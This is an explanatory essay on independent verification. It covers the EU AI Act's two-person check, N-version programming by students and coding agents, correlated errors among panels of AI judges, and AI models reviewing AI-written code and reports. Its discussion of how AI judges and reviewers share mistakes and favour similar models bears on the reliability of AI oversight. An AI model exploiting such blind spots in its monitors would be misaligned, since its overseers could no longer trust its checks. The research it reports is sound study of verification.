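Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification systems. The Act defines these as AI systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database (definition reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*). One of the European Commission's examples is a system that compares a face from a security camera with an indexed collection of pictures from the internet.

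It is less clear whether the search that found Mayfield would count. The definition covers any biometric data, and someone who leaves a fingerprint behind takes no active part in the search. But the typical system it describes monitors many people at once. Mayfield's case is therefore best used to test the rule's logic.

Under the wording reproduced by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic, an organisation may not act on the system's identification until two or more people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each of them must have the skills, the training and the authority to do so. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

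The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule until 2 December 2027. The rule will cover systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

There is a good case for the rule because it prevents an organisation from acting on a computer's match alone, or on one hurried operator's judgement. The fingerprint tests suggest that a competent second person catches most ordinary false matches, including clerical ones. Requiring both people to have authority should also make it easier for the second to say no. These benefits may be smaller for faces, since the tests involved fingerprint examiners, many of them experienced, and an organisation using face recognition may have nobody with comparable training.

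The rule's weakest point is the word "separately", which most naturally means that each person must carry out their own verification rather than just countersign the other's. It does not clearly require either person to be unaware of the other's answer. Massey examined Mayfield's print separately, and by all accounts carefully, but he knew what Green had concluded. On this looser reading, the FBI's checks in March 2004 met the rule, but the FBI still arrested the wrong man in May.

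The stricter reading would be better because it would remove the first reviewer's hint to the second, though it would not prevent social loafing. But both people would still be looking at the one candidate the computer had selected for its similarity, and that candidate misled Green without a colleague's influence. The evidence would be much better if two people marked up the crime-scene image before seeing any candidate and then chose among several candidates or none, which Article 14(5) does not require.

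The rule also sets a minimum number of confirmations but no limit on refusals. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting a particular wrong candidate, independently of the others. Two reviewers will both accept it 4% of the time. If the organisation can consult five people and act as soon as any two agree, the chance that it acts on the wrong candidate rises to 26%. When the FBI arrested Mayfield, it had three confirmations from its own laboratory and a negative result from the Spanish police.

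## Programs written separately by people and by coding agents

Every examiner who confirmed the Madrid fingerprint match was looking at a candidate already singled out as similar. Software engineers have tried a stronger second check, in which each party works out its own answer from scratch. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the programs on every input and uses the majority output.

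Using several separately written programs is appealing because, if their failures are independent, the chance that any two fail together is the product of their individual chances of failure. If three such programs each fail on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some systems use two programs and stop when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Around Gothenburg in Sweden, railway signals turned red if two signalling programs disagreed.

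### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an object on radar. The program reads up to 100 points, evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and produces 241 true-or-false outputs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's outputs differed from those of a reference program.

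The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

About half the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in borderline cases when the computer keeps only six significant digits. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of these angles.

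Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently different errors that caused failures on the same inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one way this can happen. Many of the launch conditions are true if any set of points meets a requirement. A program that wrongly rejects one set still gives the right output if another set meets the requirement. Such errors cause failures only on inputs where no other set does, so unrelated errors in two programs tend to cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop suspects that the launch problem is close to a worst case in this respect, which is a reason not to apply its exact figures to other software.

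Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and several former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 other programs, in which one of the critics had taken part, also found dependent failures.

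Both sides could agree that voting helped. The average student program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 0.004%. Knight and Leveson objected to reliability figures that assumed the programs fail independently. Regulators accept about one failure per billion flight hours for a critical aircraft system, and failures that rare cannot be observed often enough to measure how often two programs fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such systems.

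### The same task for coding agents

N-version programming never became common, largely because several teams cost several times as much as one. Coding agents have removed most of that cost. Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five coding-agent systems, which ran 23 models among them, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no usable program.

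| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs with shared failures, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs with shared failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

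The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', though Shape of Code notes that later studies of human programmers also found much lower error rates than the 1986 study. The agents' programs still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but for two of these conditions many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

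Three points can fit inside a circle much smaller than their circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, because the third point lies close to the line between the other two, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specification sets the radius at 6, a program that relies on the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

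This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. Using two vendors to get independent programs therefore helped a little, but both programs would often have had the same bug.

### How much the vote gained

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two of the three failed. Voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

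Much of that gain comes from limiting the effect of one bad program. The 48 programs failed 18,597 times in total, and the worst accounted for 10,469 of those failures, or 56%. Without it, the mean falls to about 173 failures per program. In a group of three, the other two programs usually outvote such a program, so it raises the average for single programs much more than the average for groups.

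The published figures allow a fairer comparison that leaves out the worst program. Voting failed at least once in 5,452 groups of three, with an average of about 416 failures in those groups and a maximum of 419. This would be consistent with 18 programs, including the worst one, all failing on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of those programs would fail on all 419, and there are 5,406 such groups. Without the worst program, groups of three would have averaged about 123 failures, compared with 173 for single programs, so voting would have removed 29% of failures instead of 66%. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs.

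This also explains why, in the table, a majority of three students' programs failed less often than a majority of three agents' programs, even though the agents wrote better programs. According to Bishop, no single fault appeared in more than four of the students' 27 programs. More than a third of the agents' programs shared a single fault. The usual statistic does not show this difference, because it counts an input as one shared failure whether two programs fail on it or eighteen.

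Voting did less to increase the chance of a perfect result. Of the single programs, 56% never failed, compared with 68% of the groups of three. Most of that 68% came from groups with at least two failure-free programs, which a faulty program cannot outvote. These made up 60% of all groups. The other nine percentage points came from groups in which two or three faulty programs failed on different inputs.

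Voting is useful when nobody can do enough testing to identify a failure-free program. Any of the 27 failure-free programs could have been used without a vote, but there were too few acceptance tests to identify one. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. It would take about 7,000 tests to have a 95% chance of exposing it, and someone would have to know the right answer to each one.

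Comparing programs can also help find faults before the programs are used. In one project that Bishop describes, developers examined all three programs whenever any of them disagreed, which exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as found only if a correct majority outvoted the faulty result. They found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. Voting discards useful information, because the program that disagrees may be the only correct one. Similarly, arbitrators overruled the London breast-screening AI on the cancers it alone had found.

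### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

The launch program is a single task, and no agent wrote it more than once in the same language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. A vote counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem.

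Voting raised the average score from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Because the programs shared some failures, these gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of what independent failures would have produced. With independent failures, five programs would have scored roughly 0.95.

| Share of the possible gain achieved | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
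|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models mattered most. Asking the same model again achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, and even a prompt asking for an unconventional solution made little difference. Some pairs of models complemented each other much better than others. Votes combining programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. With two weak models, adding programs sometimes made the vote worse.

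No combination of models beat the best one alone. The strongest pair scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS by itself scored 0.98. Similarly, in the launch experiment, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore probably start by finding the best model for the task. A second model is still useful if nobody knows in advance which model is best.

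These figures may understate what today's strongest models could achieve together, because the study did not include the largest models. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but several attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Eckhardt and Lee's account of hard inputs would predict this, whether or not the models share training data.

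Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs, because different failures can have the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic error of using totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Counting distinct failure patterns would have greatly overestimated the variety of the programs' reasoning.

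### When everyone works from the same specification

In these experiments, all the programs for a given task followed the same specification, so a mistake or gap in it could mislead every author. Bishop considers this the main source of shared faults in the early experiments. In a German study of reactor software, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but they included 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing removes ordinary coding slips more easily than misunderstandings, especially if the testers have read the same specification. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of a reactor protection program. Every fault found by comparing the three versions came from something the specification had left out or left unclear.

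The launch experiments are harder to classify. Knight and Leveson insisted that none of the shared faults came from their specification, which they had corrected after other researchers used it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in the same specification. Knight and Leveson's explanation seems to fit the main error better. The specification asks whether three points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius, which is clear and does not mention a circumcircle. The agents seem to have taken the same wrong shortcut in the geometry, much as the students had with angles. The specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle close to 180 degrees, but this caused far fewer failures.

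Unclear specifications and common programming mistakes need different remedies. Rewriting an unclear sentence in the specification helps every program written from it. If the sentence is clear but most programmers make the same mistake with it, the project needs a second programmer who thinks about the problem differently, or a test aimed at that mistake. Some researchers have tried giving teams different specifications, but in one experiment the same person wrote all three in different notations, so a single misunderstanding could have affected all of them.

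### Two routes to the same wrong number

Two very different programs can be guaranteed to make the same error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes such a case in a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, one from CelesTrak and the other GCAT. Among other things, the project counted the objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other listed as no longer in orbit.

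The project calculated each of seven counts in two ways and was set to fail unless the two results matched. One method used Python to read the source files, and the other ran database queries on a graph of 2.3 million statements built from those files. All seven counts matched, and the project published them, but three were wrong. Both methods found 932 contradictions between the catalogues, while Rovai's best figure is now 220.

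Both routes had imported the same list of GCAT status codes that meant an object was gone, and both treated every other code as "still in orbit". But GCAT's codes describe how one phase of a flight ended, which may not be what finally happened to the object. For example, GCAT's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends when it docked with another vehicle, whereas CelesTrak records its landing. Both are correct, but the project counted them as a contradiction. Codes for docking and similar events produced 640 of the 932 supposed contradictions.

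The two programs used different languages and data structures, but neither difference affected the meaning of the codes. Programmers working from the same specification may read it differently, but these programs shared a definition already written as code, so no input could have made them disagree about it.

A third check also gave false reassurance. A validation tool reported 3,564 problems in the graph, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts. The tool was counting the same items in the same graph, so its total would have matched whether the counts were right or wrong.

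### Going back to the source

Rovai made a second pass because the results "felt thin", and found the errors. GCAT has a page that defines every status code, and reading it would have prevented most of the false contradictions. Rovai turned the lessons into three automated checks and ran them on the original code. The first correction, which gave 261 contradictions, later turned out to contain another mistake, so it provided a second test of the checks.

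| Check against the source | Original code | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| Does every status code have a category? | Flagged nine codes without one | Flagged nothing, because the category was there but wrong |
| What kinds of record make up the contradictions? | Showed 500 cases that paired docking or attachment with a landing or impact | Showed the wrong cases, but the reader took them as confirmation |
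| Did the project read every file the source lists? | Flagged a missing file | Flagged nothing, because the check covered only part of the list |

The second column is the fairer test of the checks, since Rovai designed them with the first error in mind. The first correction treated every explosion or collision as the end of an object. In GCAT, however, the object or a piece of it may continue in a later phase, which appears in a separate file that the project had never used. This mistake affected 42 of the 261 contradictions. None of the three checks flagged them, and Rovai found them by reading the definitions line by line. Even 220 is not completely certain, because a different GCAT file gives 219.

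A check against the source is better than a second calculation for catching this kind of error, but the person who reads the source can misread it again, and an automated check can then enforce the new misreading.

### Asking a model for an independent route

Developers now often ask an AI model to write this sort of second calculation. Rovai tested whether the second calculation would be independent by showing three Claude models the faulty code and asking each for another way to get the count. Some prompts asked for an "independent" route, some said the new calculation must not share code with the first, and some also included GCAT's definitions of the codes. Each model made five attempts at each of five prompts, for 75 attempts in all.

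Seventy-two of the 75 programs returned 932. When the prompt included the definitions, 29 of 30 still did. Comments in one program correctly described an exploded object as continuing as debris, but the program sorted the codes so that it counted the same cases as the original. A reviewer would have seen new names, new code and accurate references to the documentation.

Of the other three programs, one misread the file and returned zero. Two gave no count because they met codes they could not classify. Only one of those two would have exposed the original mistake, because the model had added its own check that every code had a category.

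In the terms used for nurses and radiologists, these were all primed checks, because every model had seen the code behind the first answer. The experiment did not include models given only the question and the source files, so it cannot show how much of the copying came from seeing the code. The models also came from one company and could not look anything up, including the file that would have settled the question about explosions and collisions. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rely on the word "independent" in a prompt. A developer who wants an independent second program should not show the second model the first one, and should then check which inputs and definitions the new program uses.

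### What agreement between programs verifies

Agreement between separately written programs is good evidence against mistakes their authors are unlikely to share. In the 1986 experiment, one student forgot to set a function's result in one branch, which caused 607 failures. A second program would usually expose a slip like that. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the authors understood the problem, because they may have misread the same sentence or taken the same shortcut. Bishop warns that relying too much on diverse software may bring only "high conformity to the wrong specification".

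The same limit applies when the second program is a test or a formal specification (a precise statement of what the code should do, which a computer can check). An agent that misunderstands a request can write code and tests that agree but are both wrong, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misunderstanding from the first agent's code, explanations or tests. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which a model's program and a separately generated specification contained the same error. A specification can also be so loose that it accepts many wrong programs, in which case agreement with it is almost no evidence that a program is correct.

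Seeing faulty code can also distort the specification a model writes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models sometimes described an incorrect program's behavior instead of the behavior in the written requirement, even when the program was simple. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a valid specification that also matched the requirement.

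The satellite project could have found its weak point before publication, because shared code is easy to list. Both routes imported four lists of codes and two file-reading functions from one module. Comparing the routes could not have tested these six items, so each needed a separate check against GCAT or CelesTrak.

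## Panels of AI judges

A computer can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, but it can't check a summary, a diagnosis or an essay this way. Someone has to read it and decide whether it is good. Developers now often give that job to a language model, called a judge, which marks an answer right or wrong, scores it or picks the better of two.

Researchers use panels of AI judges mainly because human judges are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores planned for each result, or more than 10,000 in all. Experts could not provide that many, so three AI models did the scoring, and the study compared their scores with 300 from expert panels.

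A single AI judge can be inconsistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of two answers was swapped. Developers add judges from other companies, hoping that such quirks will cancel out. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost.

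In theory, a panel could be much more accurate than a single judge. If nine independent judges were each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority would be right 90% of the time.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In two (MNLI and SNLI), the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. Kohli also used a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which the judge chooses the better of two AI answers.

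| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would have achieved. It tied with its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other datasets.

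That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but two others beat it on MNLI. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so a developer with no labelled examples would do better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been with independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. A system that sends only disagreements to a person would miss all 29 errors.

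### How little a tenth judge adds

Kohli defines effective votes with a standard formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance as the average of the judges' n votes. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. If the votes are correlated, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single vote.

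Nine judges are worth exactly two votes when 1 + 8ρ equals 4.5, so their average correlation, ρ, must be about 0.44. Kohli measured this correlation on RewardBench. On MNLI it was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. At that same correlation, ten judges would be worth 2.21 votes and a hundred would be worth 2.52. The total cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 2.56, however many judges a developer adds.

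The number of effective votes doesn't show how accurate a panel is. Kohli's panel was right 92.7% of the time with 1.99 effective votes and 72.0% of the time with 2.18. The number also doesn't show whether the panel will beat its best member, which depends partly on how much better that member is than the rest.

The correlation between verdicts helps predict how much a jury will gain from voting. Yang and colleagues formed juries by asking one model the same question several times. Predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 8 to 9 percentage points, but allowing for the measured correlation reduced the error to less than one point. Their correction assumes that the chance of a correct verdict varies from item to item, which is Eckhardt and Lee's idea of difficulty. On one dataset, the correlation between repeated answers was between 0.66 and 0.97, so asking the same judge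 again added very little.

### Different developers, same mistakes

Using judges from different companies helped only slightly. In Kohli's MNLI test, pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Having the judges reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's effective votes, to 1.94.

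Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

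More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' estimates imply that when two models are both wrong, they agree about 13 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy than if both are average. Having the same developer adds only about two points. On the second leaderboard, the accuracy effect is about five points and the developer effect is nearly seven.

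Random choice is too low a baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two unconnected models that are both wrong will agree 53.5% of the time. Much of the 60% may therefore come from the questions rather than similarities in how companies build their models. The cause matters to someone looking for a less similar model, but a panel that chooses the tempting option is wrong either way.

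Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of shared mistakes called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on the models' accuracy. Two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right will both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, so they agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

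Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 newer models on the same three inference datasets as Kohli. The panel was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The formula gives an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's nine judges. The higher correlation fits the trend Goel and colleagues found, although the newer panel also included more models per developer.

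### Judges give higher marks to similar models

Shared mistakes can also distort the scores a judge gives. Goel and colleagues had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' answers to hard questions. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which showed how accurate the models were.

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models with higher CAPA similarity to themselves, including models from other families. This relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

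The judges may simply have accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and models similar to a judge give those answers more often. Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used a judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

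### Some shared errors may not be errors

Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. On such items, a judge that differs from the most common human answer may only be giving a defensible minority answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, 36 of which came from this third. On average, 35% of the human annotators had given the panel's wrong answer.

Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli's independence predictions also allow for how much people disagreed about each item, but this accounted for only 7% of the MNLI shortfall, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely.

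Kohli takes this as evidence that shared difficulty alone cannot explain the correlation. But Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, and an item can be easy for people and hard for almost every language model. The result may show only that human disagreement poorly predicts which items are hard for models. That would be a good reason to pair an AI judge with a person.

Wrong answer keys are another problem, because all the models that know the right answer then seem to make the same mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors that benchmarks had inherited from their sources, and questions with no stable best answer. It mentions faulty keys in MMLU-Pro, from which Goel and colleagues took their questions for judges.

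Faulty answer keys could make errors look more correlated as models improve. If 3% of the keys are wrong, they account for at most 6% of the apparent errors when a model scores 50%, but up to 30% when it scores 90%. The two models in the Qwen example scored far below 90%, so faulty keys probably explain little of that result. They could matter much more in tests of today's strongest models.

Li and colleagues compared the panel's split of votes with the split among 100 people, rather than choosing a single correct answer. On this measure, the 32 judges matched human opinion about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. Another measure, based on how varied the judges' errors were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. A panel's value therefore depends on what its user wants from it, but all these figures are far below 32, the number of judges.

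### Beyond language inference

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kish's formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models shared errors when marking work against a list of criteria. Its data could not show whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

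A panel can still be useful when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked labels on 12,726 product descriptions with seven models, each under three prompts. The 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority vote did better than any single combination. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Nogueira and colleagues also found, in votes among programs, that changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

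Those accuracy figures are somewhat too high, because experts decided only the cases where the majority contradicted the original label. In a separate sample of 400 cases where the majority agreed with the label, an expert overturned 12. None of the 12 was among the sample's 100 unanimous verdicts, which suggests that unanimity is more trustworthy when the questions are clear. Still, if 3% of such unanimous verdicts were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time.

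All of these tasks have short answers that researchers can easily compare. Kohli warns that correlations may differ when models review code or judge long pieces of writing.

### What better aggregation can recover

A simple majority gives every judge an equal vote, so a better way of combining the votes might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the simple majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any dataset. Weights that accounted for the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

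Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) had more success in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. An Ising model gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a coupling, which describes how strongly they tend to vote alike. In the most flexible version, both the tendencies and the couplings can depend on the true answer. The method estimates them from the votes, without needing the correct answers.

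Modelling how the judges' votes depend on one another can help. If three near-identical judges vote yes and two unrelated ones vote no, the result by simple majority is yes, but a model that accounts for the duplication can count the three as little more than one vote.

The amount of agreement among judges can also help identify the correct label. Suppose every judge votes yes half the time on both toxic and harmless comments, but the judges mostly agree with one another on toxic comments and split on harmless ones. The pattern of votes can then distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, even though no single vote can. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, in a case like this, the error rate of the best rule approaches zero as the number of judges grows. A rule that assumes independence can only pick the more common label every time.

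They then tested six judges on three real tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Most flexible Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains cast doubt on Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from such a panel. Effective votes measure the value of an average, and a rule that uses the whole pattern of votes can get more from the same panel. But the tasks differed, and Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their method with other voting rules, not with the best single judge.

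A method that uses only the votes cannot distinguish between two items on which the judges voted identically. In Kohli's MNLI test, the judges were unanimously right on 290 items and unanimously wrong on 29. Overturning every unanimous verdict would fix 29 errors but create 290 new ones. Overturning only the unanimous verdicts for one label would help only if most of those verdicts were wrong. Otherwise, finding the 29 errors requires other evidence, such as a source document or a checker with different weaknesses.

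A method that works without correct answers may also treat a bias shared by the judges as the truth. If every judge prefers long answers, their votes may track length more closely than quality. *From Many Voices to One* tries to separate shared bias from quality by making assumptions about the structure of the correlations between judges. It is hard to know whether such assumptions hold without some labelled examples.

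The couplings are also hard to estimate for a large panel, because the most flexible model needs two for each pair of judges. Six judges form 15 pairs, but 32 form 496. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved results about the best possible rule when the couplings are known, but they have not proved that a model fitted to real votes will come close to that rule.

### Choosing the members

A developer can also change which judges are on the panel. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five or seven judges from their 32 models, on the three inference datasets and a set of online comments. In every case, some other panel was more accurate and more varied in its errors than the panel of the most accurate judges. Replacing at most two members raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The replacements were individually less accurate but repeated fewer of the other judges' mistakes.

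Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) also cites research showing that a combination of models rarely beats its strongest member. A developer who has labelled examples should therefore test the best single judge before paying for a panel.

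## AI reviewers of AI-written work

A panel of judges usually marks answers that other models wrote. Many developers now use a simpler arrangement, in which an AI writes code or a report and an AI then reviews it. The developer can make the reviewer differ from the writer in three ways. The reviewer can work in a new conversation, where it does not see how the writer reached the result. It can receive different information, such as the finished work without the original request, or it can be a different model.

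Sending work to another company's model usually changes the conversation as well, and often the information the reviewer sees, so developers can easily confuse the effects of these changes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) treats them as separate kinds of independence and tries to measure what each contributes.

### Starting a new conversation

Song tested ten ways of reviewing on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model had planted five errors in each piece, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function, for 150 in all. Reviewers listed the problems they found, and a program matched their lists against the planted errors. Song ran each way of reviewing three times on every piece, for a total of 900 reviews.

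The model caught 28.3% of the seeded errors when it reviewed its work in the conversation where it had written it, and 27.1% when it saw only the finished work in a new conversation. The reviews in a new conversation raised fewer false alarms, so they scored slightly higher on F1 (28.6 versus 27.1 out of 100), which combines the share of errors caught with the share of reported problems that were seeded errors. The difference in F1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

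This comparison also changed two things at once, because the reviewer in the original conversation could still see the request and the reviewer in the new conversation could not. An earlier report by Song found a significant advantage for the new conversation, but it tested only the first of the three runs, in which the new conversation scored 37.2, compared with about 24 in the other two.

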